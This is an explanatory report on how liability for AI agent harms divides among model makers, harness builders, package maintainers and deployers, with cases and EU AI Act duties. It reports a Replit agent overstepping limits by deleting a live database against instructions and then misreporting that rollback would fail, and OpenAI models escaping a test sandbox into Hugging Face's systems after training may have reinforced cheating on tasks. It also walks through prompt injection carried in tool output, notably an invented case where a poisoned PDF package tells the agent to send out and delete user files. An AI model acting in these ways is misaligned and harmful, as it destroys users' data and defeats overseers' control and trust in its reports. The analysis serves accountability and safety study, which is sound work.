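# Dividing Responsibility for AI Agent Harms Among Model Makers, Harness Builders and Package Maintainers

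## The parts of an agent, the people who make them, and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. Like a chatbot, an agent can answer a question about a folder of files, but it can also rename, send or delete the files. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and schedule meetings. Because people approve only some of the steps, a mistaken step can do damage before anyone notices. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

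Deciding who pays for such damage is hard because one organisation rarely makes the whole agent. One company trains the AI model, another may write the software that runs it, and a third may offer the finished product to customers. The software that runs the model also depends on many smaller pieces of software, some of which volunteers publish for free. Both laws and contracts can divide responsibility among these companies and volunteers. In the European Union, the relevant laws include the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of digital products) and the Product Liability Directive (on compensation for defective products). In the United States and other common-law countries, where judges' past decisions make up much of the law, victims mostly rely on rules about carelessness and defective products.

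### One request, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks a file assistant to find the duplicate invoices in a folder and delete them. The request goes first to the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. One tool lists files, another reads a document, and another deletes files. The harness sends all of this to the model as text.

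The model cannot open a folder. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs for it. In the usual arrangement the developer's own code then runs the operation and sends back the result. The model never receives that code. In the invoice case its first output might be a request to list the folder. The harness checks whether its settings permit this, runs the tool, adds the list of files to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. (Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the same cycle of checking, running and returning.)

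Next the model outputs a request to read one of the invoices. Extracting text from a PDF is tedious to program, so the harness builder has probably installed a package, which is reusable software that other software installs and relies on, to do it. The package turns the file into plain text, the harness passes the text to the model, and the model compares it with the text of the other invoices. Eventually the model outputs a request to delete a particular file. The harness checks its permissions again and refuses, asks the user, or deletes the file. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary answer instead of a tool request.

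So the harness deleted the file, but the model chose which file to delete, based on text that a package produced. Text in an invoice also sits in the same conversation as the user's request, and a model can treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a reported case in the code editor Cursor, where text from outside users passed through the same channel as trusted commands and could act on a database with the agent's authority.

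Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, and their distinction between sandboxing and permissions matters a good deal for blame. A sandbox limits which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach. Permissions determine which actions within those limits need approval. Either can fail while the other works. For example, a process that stays inside its sandbox can still destroy something in its workspace that nobody authorised it to touch. Standing instructions, such as telling the model never to delete without asking, are weaker than both because they are only text for the model to read, and nothing enforces them.

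The same model also behaves differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite preliminary experiments at OpenAI in which a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell more than 100-fold when it ran under a production harness and its instructions instead of a research set-up. The size of that drop is specific to one evaluation, but the result suggests that a model maker's safety test is weak evidence about a customer's product if it is run without the harness the customer will use.

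### Who makes each part, and what they can see

IMDA convened a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives, who listed what each actor behind an agent does and does not control. Three rows of the table below largely follow that list. The row on maintainers does not, because the group's nine kinds of actor do not include the people who review changes to a package and publish its releases. The closest is the "tooling provider", who supplies tools for agents to call, but someone who maintains a PDF reader may never have thought about agents.

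| Party | Can see | Can change | Usual income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Text that reaches its servers, if it hosts the model; not the code behind the tools | Training, built-in safeguards, terms of use; can cut off a customer, unless the customer has downloaded the model | Usage fees and subscriptions |
| Harness builder | Its own code and the packages it installs; little of how each customer uses the product | Tools, default permissions, sandbox, handling of updates | Licence fees or subscriptions; some builders give the harness away |
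| Maintainer | The package's source code and bug reports; not most of the products that install it | The next release; not the copies already in use | Often none |
| Deployer, which puts the agent to use under its own authority | Its users, its data and, usually, records of what the agent did | Permissions, approval steps, monitoring, whether the service stays on | Payments from customers, or savings in its own business |

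The EU AI Act has its own categories for some of these parties, chiefly "provider" and "deployer". One company can also hold several of the roles. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and Claude Code, a harness for them. It runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so the model maker also executes those actions. Anthropic has also trained Claude on particular tool formats, which it recommends to developers because Claude uses them more reliably. A bad tool call in one of these formats is hard to attribute to the model or the harness alone.

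Records of what an agent did tend to be held downstream, by the deployer or user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's own machine, and copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the change. The undo function does not cover remote systems such as databases. In a dispute, the deployer or user may therefore hold the best evidence of what the agent did, while the model maker holds the evidence of how the model came to behave that way, and the maintainer probably holds neither.

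The parties also differ in what they earn. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 open-source maintainers, 60% of whom described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* divides that 60% into the 44% of respondents who would have welcomed pay and the 16% who did not want it. It adds that 24% of respondents did the work as part of a salaried job and 25% received some money from donation programmes. Tidelift's business was paying maintainers, so its respondents may not be typical, but the general picture is not much disputed. Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026) likewise describes many of the projects that modern infrastructure depends on as the work of small teams or single people with little time.

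### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on which companies supply the parts of an agent. The researchers chose 30 prominent general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and searched public documents, up to the end of 2025, for 45 pieces of information about each. Nearly all of the 30 depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers run their own models. Nine products let customers choose among model suppliers, which slightly reduces this dependence, but a fault in one widely used model could still appear in many products at once, under many brand names.

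Outsiders can learn little about how safe these products are. The researchers checked eight safety items for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Products for businesses did worst, with information missing for 66% of the items, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Twenty-three products were entirely closed-source, and seven developers had published the code of their harness or framework.

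A blank entry does not prove that a company did no testing, because Staufer and colleagues used only public sources. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies responded in substance. The findings are also almost a year old. Still, there is little sign that the model makers were becoming more open in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that their average score on a separate transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

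One product in the Index, from the business software maker HubSpot, resembles the file assistant. Customers fill in templates to build agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer, and note that neither can fully control or see the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". That seems right as a description of who can vouch for an agent's safety, but it is not a finding about the law, which can hold a company liable for a product whose parts it never inspected.

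### Duty, liability and contractual promise

The word "responsible" can refer to a duty or to liability, which are easy to confuse. A duty is something the law requires a party to do before any harm occurs, and a regulator enforces it. Liability is the obligation to compensate someone after harm has occurred. A company that skips a required security test has breached a duty and may be fined, but if the breach harms nobody, there is nobody to compensate. Conversely, a company can meet every regulatory duty and still owe compensation to someone its product injured.

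A contract binds only the parties to it. A deployer and a harness builder can agree in advance that the builder will cover losses from faulty updates, and IMDA's working group considered contracts an efficient way for businesses to settle who bears such losses. But a deployer's client whose data leaks is not a party to that agreement and ordinarily cannot enforce it. The agreement also doesn't reduce what the deployer owes the client; it only lets the deployer seek reimbursement from the builder. The group also warned that the side with less bargaining power, often a consumer, may accept most of the risk.

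Negligence, one form of liability, is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed that care. IMDA lists what a claimant must prove, which is much the same across common-law countries: a duty of care, a breach of it, loss caused by the breach, a close enough connection between the breach and the loss, and the amount of the loss. The duty of care here is a step in a claim for compensation, and no regulator enforces it. Whether the harm was foreseeable matters throughout the inquiry. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, notes that courts look to industry standards, research and official guidance to decide what reasonable care required. Most of that material is still new for agents.

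Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that US courts usually apply it to defective products, and that the injured person can bring a claim against anyone in the supply chain. Claims over services usually depend on whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has features of both, and Gabison and Xian think that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. If an agent is classified as a service, the victim has to prove that someone was careless, using records that other people hold.

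Two more rules apply when several parties are liable. Joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of them. Recourse lets a party that has paid the victim recover part of the money from the others who were also responsible. Together, these rules mean that if one liable party has no money, the others bear the shortfall instead of the victim.

Most packages also come with an open-source licence that contains an "as is" clause. Under the widely used MIT License, the authors supply the software without any warranty that it works or is safe, and state that they will not be liable for claims or damages arising from it. Whether a court would uphold that exclusion of liability depends on the country and on who is suing, and a person who lost files to somebody else's agent never accepted the licence.

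### An invented case: the file assistant

The following case and its figures are invented. In January 2028 an office-software firm, the deployer, offers a file assistant to its customers. It has bought the harness from a specialist company and pays a model maker for access to a commercial model. The harness reads documents using a package that one volunteer maintains and distributes under an "as is" licence. The deployer has contracts with its customers and its two suppliers. Nobody has an agreement with the volunteer beyond the licence.

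An attacker obtains the volunteer's password, takes over the account and publishes a malicious release of the package, which the harness installs. The package runs inside a sandbox, with no network access and no ability to change files, so the attacker's code cannot send or delete the customers' files directly. But it can alter the text it returns, and it adds to each document an instruction to send the user's files to an outside address and then delete them. The model responds with the matching tool requests, and the harness carries them out. It can already send files because customers want that feature.

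Before the deployer switches the assistant off, 400 consumers have lost private files, which costs them 500 euros each, or 200,000 euros in total. One business customer has lost 800,000 euros, bringing the total loss to 1,000,000 euros. Nobody finds the attacker.

Real attacks have begun this way. heise online's *After major npm attack* describes how, in September 2025, self-replicating malware used maintainers' compromised accounts to spread through dozens of JavaScript packages on npm, a registry (a public server from which developers download packages). npm has been tightening its rules since. The Hacker News (2026) reports that from January 2027 npm plans to stop a common type of access token from publishing releases directly. A release submitted with such a token would go public only after a person approves it with two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the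 password. The volunteer's package is on a different registry, which has no such rule.

Each of the four parties did something that the victims could hold against it:

- The volunteer had not turned on two-factor login, so the password alone was enough.
- The harness builder's software installed new package releases without checking them, and its default settings let the assistant delete files without asking the user.
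- The model maker's model followed a suspicious instruction that arrived inside a document and had nothing to do with what the user had asked for.
- The deployer received a warning about the new release two days before the first loss, and its staff ignored it.

Each of the four has a defense. The volunteer was giving the work away, and the registry did not require two-factor login. The harness builder can point out that quick automatic updates also deliver security fixes, though that doesn't explain the delete rights. The model maker could not see the package and had no say over the permissions. The deployer's best argument is that it gets many such warnings and most are false alarms. This defense is weaker than the others because by then only the deployer had both the warning and the off switch.

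## Tracing a harm to the part that failed

Before anyone can weigh the four parties' defences, an investigator has to establish what the agent did and which parts led it to do so. The investigator first identifies which versions of the model, harness and packages were running, then recovers the agent's log. The next step is to ask, for each part, whether the harm would still have happened if that part had worked properly. Often several parts contributed, so the investigator finally lists the failures in chronological order to separate the first cause from later missed chances to stop the harm. Different organisations hold the records for each step.

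| Step | Records it needs | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the versions | Model version and settings | Model maker; also the deployer, if the harness logged them |
| | Harness version, permissions and standing instructions | Harness builder and deployer |
| | Exact package files and the times of installation | Whoever installed the harness; the registry has the upload times |
| Recover the log | Messages, tool requests, tool results, approvals | Deployer or user |
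| Test each part | A saved state from before the harm, and access to the same model | Deployer for the state, model maker for the model |
| Order the failures | Logins, release history, security warnings | Registry, maintainer and deployer |

### Versions and logs

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list a product's software components, but names and version numbers alone do not prove which code ran. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the main registry for Python packages, recommends a lock file, which fixes the version of every package and records its checksum, a short string that changes if anybody alters the package. Without a lock file, the same installation command can fetch different code on different days. The harness builder may then have to use installation logs to work out which code a customer had on the day of the harm.

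The exact version of a hosted model is harder to identify and retest. A deployer can log the name of the version it requested, but only the model maker can confirm what ran on its servers or keep that version available for tests.

The log should include the text each tool returned as well as the model's requests. In the file assistant case, a log of requests alone would show the model's requests to send and delete a customer's files, with no apparent reason for them. It would omit the altered text that came from the package, so the model would look like the only part at fault.

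### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A finished log can show that a strange document arrived just before a bad decision, but not that the document caused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators must rerun the agent to support a claim that something it had seen caused its behavior. The investigator restores a saved state from the middle of the run, changes only the suspected item in what the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. If the agent has already deleted a file, the rerun has to start before the deletion, because correcting the agent's text does not bring the file back.

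Restoring a state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of the model. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states; at a 20% failure rate, they departed in 20. The saved copies lacked the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Even without it, restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, which should worry an expert witness, because repeating a faulty replay would have given the same wrong history each time. None of the departures changed the final result of the task, but the experiment did not test how much they would matter with a real model. An exact replay may be impossible for hosted models, in which case the investigator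 has to run each version many times and compare how often the harmful action occurs.

*CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, applies the same idea to the parts of an agent. Where feasible, its procedure replays a confirmed failure, changing the model, the instructions, and the tools or harness one at a time. If the replays cannot isolate one cause, the case stays labeled as "unknown" or as having several causes. This is a good rule for an expert's report too, even though a court may still have to decide who pays.

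Several parts can pass the test. If a harm needed both a malicious package and a careless permission, correcting either would have prevented it, so both are causes. The order of events then shows who started the trouble and who could have stopped it, but not who was careless, which is a separate legal question.

### LiteLLM: from a security scanner to a stolen password

LiteLLM is a package that lets software call many companies' models in one standard way, and many agent tools install it. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. Company executives were in charge of LiteLLM, rather than an unpaid volunteer. Its chief executive and chief technology officer signed the account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

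Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, on 19 March. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the system also ran all its steps in one shared environment and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. They believe the malicious scanner read those credentials, which let the attackers upload releases directly to PyPI.

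The LiteLLM releases began with the compromise of another supplier's scanner, which itself began with an earlier theft. LiteLLM's three weaknesses were missed chances to contain the compromise. An investigator can nearly always trace such a chain one link further back, but the useful links for compensation are those where an identifiable party could have acted differently.

Accounts of how long the releases were available differ by a factor of almost four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, whose engineer helped uncover the attack, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI, which quarantined the releases, recorded 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads.

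PyPI's figure is the right one. In FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, the engineer's own record shows a fresh download of the malicious release succeeding at 11:58, after both shorter periods had ended. The engineer emailed PyPI that same minute. PyPI puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counted from 10:39. The quarantine would then have come at about 13:11. A deployer that installed LiteLLM at 12:30 and relied on the 40-minute figure would wrongly rule out the package as a cause.

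The engineer's record also shows a trace in practice. After a laptop froze under some 11,000 processes, the engineer asked Claude Code to investigate. It first attributed the freeze to a runaway loop of its own and said the suspicious commands were not malware. The forced restart had destroyed some diagnostic data, but the code editor's log had recorded a download of LiteLLM at 10:58, and the installer's cache still held the malicious file. Together they showed that the editor had started an add-on that depended on LiteLLM, and that nothing had fixed LiteLLM's version. The engineer's main project used an older, fixed version and was safe.

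A computer could have the package without running the attack, because the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded one particular component. In 1.82.8, the code ran whenever Python started. Datadog therefore advises responders to separate computers that had the package from those where the malicious code probably ran, but not to call a computer safe without proof.

Downstream choices determined much of the exposure. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. Customers who used LiteLLM's official server image were not affected because the image fixed its package versions. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports at least four class actions against Mercor, an AI staffing company that used LiteLLM. To the people whose data leaked, the visible defendant was Mercor, which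 held the data but was two suppliers away from the scanner.

### Replit: an instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' applications. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

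The model and Replit's platform both pass the counterfactual test. The model would not have requested the deletion if it had followed the instruction, and even then the request would have failed if the platform had kept the agent's development work away from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

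The second failure seems more important for dividing responsibility, because Replit controlled the permissions that could have made the deletion impossible. The customer could give instructions but had no easy way to enforce them in the set-up at the time. The false statement about the rollback also shows why an investigator should check an agent's explanation of its own conduct, which is more generated text, against backups, database records and the harness's log.

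### OpenAI and Hugging Face: one company in two roles

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the harness, so an outsider with a claim did not need to divide blame between the model maker and the harness operator. OpenAI still had to separate the model's faults from the harness's to prevent a repeat.

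OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) finds causes in both the models and how OpenAI ran them. Training may have reinforced a habit of cheating on tasks, and the models kept going on problems they could not solve. OpenAI also ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A previously unknown flaw in another company's software contributed too, and OpenAI disclosed it to the vendor. Because OpenAI chose what to test and under what safeguards, the flaw is unlikely to explain the whole incident.

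OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents behaving in unauthorised ways. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and the tests resumed. When one part of an organisation has a warning that another part needs, it is hard to say when "the company" knew of the danger.

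Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July. For those four days, Hugging Face had records of the attack's effects and OpenAI had records of its origin, but nobody had put them together. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report from Hugging Face, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI later published its own technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately. Few victims can expect this much cooperation, especially from a company they are suing.

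### How well automated tracing works

Nobody can read 17,600 actions quickly, so researchers have tried to automate the job with language models. A common test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by systems of several AI agents working together. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, language models found the right step in only 25.5% of runs on one part of the dataset and 8.8% on the other.

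Newer models make tracing more accurate, but they still often get it wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three original methods with current models in October 2026. Depending on the method and model, they named the right agent in 41% to 64% of runs and the right step in 15% to 38%. *DeFA*'s own method first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps, then follows suspected errors through that map. At best, it named the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%. In one run, an agent fetched a correct film ranking, a second agent left out a film when comparing it with another list, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error, although the mistake became visible only in the answer.

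Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then inserted an error, so they know where each failure began. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this dataset, and identified the responsible agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs that tested for this. Much of the improvement comes from the dataset. When the same model was given the whole log and asked to find the error, it chose the right step in about 70% of the newer runs, against 18% on Who&When. Inserted errors seem easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own. Failures in hand-built systems remain hard to trace. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% step accuracy on the automatically generated part of Who&When but only 29.3% on the hand-built part.

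Some of the answers in such datasets may not be causes. Naagarajan and Streif studied simulated customer-service agents for airlines and shops, which mostly failed by giving up early. A rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They then used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In those 66 failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

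Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested AI judges' verdicts on failed programming tasks by restarting the agent from successive points and measuring its chance of success. At 66% of the steps that the judges had labelled as the first mistake, the chance of success did not fall. Judges built on different families of models agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest judges found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. An AI judge asked to identify what went wrong will tend to blame something, which seriously weakens its verdict as evidence against a particular company.

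These tests also differ from a dispute over compensation because the "responsible agent" in the datasets is one of several AI agents in a log, not one of several suppliers. A tracer that correctly identified the step at which the file assistant's model asked to send the files would still have to establish the other three parties' failures, and the agent's log may not include the unchecked installation or the ignored warning. Investigators can use automated tracing to decide where to look first, but they need a replay and the other parties' records to establish responsibility.

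### The case for mandatory traceability

A company that makes the whole agent has a reason to keep good logs, because it needs them to fix its own product. That reason weakens when there are several suppliers. The deployer pays to store a log that may mostly help its harness builder, or that may prove the deployer's own fault. A model maker gains little by keeping an old version available so that someone can test a claim against it. The victim needs all of these records but doesn't control them, and one missing record can make the harm impossible to trace even if the other suppliers kept theirs. This is the best argument for legally requiring every supplier that runs part of an agent to record the versions in use and give each request a common reference number, so that an investigator could match one company's log to another's.

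Suppliers can also make the origin of their software easier to check. LiteLLM has begun to sign its server images cryptographically so that users can confirm who released them. Users who check the signature could detect a release that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password, unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key.

The main drawback of detailed logs is the risk to privacy. A log detailed enough to reveal a hidden instruction includes the document that contained it, along with all the user's other documents that the agent read. Such a log is also a target for thieves. FutureSearch's engineer had to redact internal details before publishing the LiteLLM investigation, which had turned up passwords and access keys in local files. Storing only checksums of documents would protect their contents better, but investigators could not tell what an altered document had contained unless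 a copy survived elsewhere.

Storing text is less of an obstacle if the harness logs each new message only once. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so a log that keeps every request in full grows with the square of the number of steps. A run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 words would produce a log of about 5 million words, compared with 100,000 if each message is logged once. Saved states for replay can be much larger, since they may include files and databases.

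A workable rule would base how long records are kept on how sensitive they are. Deployers and harness builders could keep records of versions, tool requests and approvals for years, delete document contents after a few weeks, and preserve everything they still have once someone reports harm. Harms that emerge slowly would still be hard to trace, because the contents might be gone before anyone complained. The rule should not apply to package maintainers, who have no such logs. They can supply a public release history, which the registry usually keeps already.

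### Tracing the file assistant

In the invented case, the investigator starts with the deployer's installation records, which show when the harness fetched the new release of the document reader. The registry's records show that that release came from the volunteer's account. The agent's log shows the added instruction in the documents, followed by the model's requests to send and delete files.

The investigator then builds an isolated copy of the system with test documents and a harmless address. Suppose the model maker still offers the same version of the model. With the malicious release installed, the model follows the added instruction in 80 of 100 runs. With the previous release, it makes no requests to send or delete anything. This shows that the altered text caused the requests, though the other 20 runs show that the model's compliance was not inevitable.

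The other failures need less machinery:

- Two-factor login would have stopped this attacker. It is not a complete defence: PyPI has required it of publishers since 2024, and LiteLLM's attackers got round it with stolen publishing credentials.
- Had the harness waited before installing new releases, the malicious one would probably have been caught first. PyPI gives three days as an example of such a delay. A prompt before each deletion would have saved the files of any user who answered no, though copies would still have gone to the attacker.
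- Had the deployer acted on the warning and switched the assistant off, none of the 1,000,000 euros would have been lost.

Each of the four parties could therefore have prevented at least part of the harm, so the counterfactual test does not single one out. The account was stolen before the unchecked installation, and the deployer's warning came before the model first obeyed the instruction and before the harness deleted a file without asking. The evidence is weakest for the theft, because only the registry's login records can confirm that the attacker got in with the password alone, and the registry has no contract with the deployer, the harness builder or any of the victims.

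## Finding each party's duties under the EU AI Act

Once an investigator has traced a harm to the parts that failed, a regulator needs to know what the law required of the people behind those parts. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 contains most AI-specific duties. A second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act covers anyone who supplies AI systems or general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the supplier is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act does not govern compensation, so victims have to sue under other laws.

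A party's duties depend on the answers to three questions:

1. Does the party supply a general-purpose AI model, supply a complete AI system, use a system, or supply a component?
2. Is the system high-risk?
3. Has anyone put a new name on the system, modified it or given it a new purpose?

### Which role a party has

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many kinds of system. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models behind most agents are examples. A model on its own is not an AI system, because it needs other components, such as a user interface. Under the Act, the "provider" of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal purposes.

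The name on the product therefore matters more than who wrote most of the code. A company that buys a harness, connects it to a hosted model and sells the result under its own brand is the provider of an AI system, and its business customers are deployers. A consumer who uses the product at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that supplying a system for free still counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so a company that gives away its agent to win customers can also be a provider.

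A harness without a model is harder to classify. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, and a harness can do little of that until someone connects a model, so its builder is probably a component supplier. A builder that ships the harness already connected to a model is a system provider. A package that extracts text from PDFs is a component in either case.

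### Whether the system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first category covers AI in products that EU safety law regulates and that need an outside check before sale, such as some medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. A provider may classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but an authority can overrule that judgment.

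Most AI systems are not high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for companies, cites an estimate from when the Act was first proposed that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This is hard to apply to a general agent, which can sort both invoices and job applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a Commission proposal under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials otherwise showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

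This rule comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May. The guidelines were still a draft in September, when *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, listed questions that providers could not yet answer, including where a system begins and ends. The draft treats AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system, so a company could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a recruitment agent into harmless-looking modules. It remains unclear whether the system also includes ordinary software that the agent connects to, such as a customer database.

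The high-risk duties have not started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow were late. The first, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Most of the Act's other rules already apply, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Sources from before the Omnibus, including some of the Service Desk's answers, still give the old dates.

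### The duties and the maximum fines

| Role | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Article 53: documentation for authorities and for builders downstream, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 16: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity; an assessment before sale; registration; correction of faults | Same |
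| Provider of any other system | Article 50: tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and mark AI-generated content | Same |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Article 26: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, keep logs for at least six months | Same |
| Deployer of any other system | Article 50: disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | Same |
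| Supplier of a component for a high-risk system | Article 25(4): a written agreement with the system's provider | Left to national law in the 2024 text |

The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, so a model maker with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million. For small and medium-sized system providers and deployers, the limit is the lower amount. A harness builder that counted as a system provider and had a turnover of 20 million euros would therefore face at most 600,000. Anyone who engages in a prohibited practice, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. For giving authorities false information, the fine can be up to 7.5 million euros or 1%.

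Article 99, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lists the duties that carry the 15-million-euro fine, and Article 25, in the last row of the table, is not on the list. A supplier that refused to sign an agreement would therefore face only whatever penalty its member state had created, while the provider that failed to get the supplier's help could still face the full fine for an inadequate system.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, while the Commission's AI Office enforces those for models. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that since the Omnibus, the AI Office also handles systems whose provider made the underlying model. It would be responsible for Anthropic's Claude Code, for example. A national authority would usually be responsible for another company's agent that runs on Claude, so two regulators could end up dealing with the same fault in Claude.

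### When somebody else becomes the provider

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces the amended rule on changes of role. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Article 16, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
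- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

Only the rule on names lets contracts allocate the duties differently. A deployer that repurposes an agent cannot give up its new status by contract, though it can ask a supplier to reimburse its costs. Under a separate rule, a manufacturer of certain regulated products, such as lifts or toys, is the provider of an AI safety component that it sells or puts into service under its own name.

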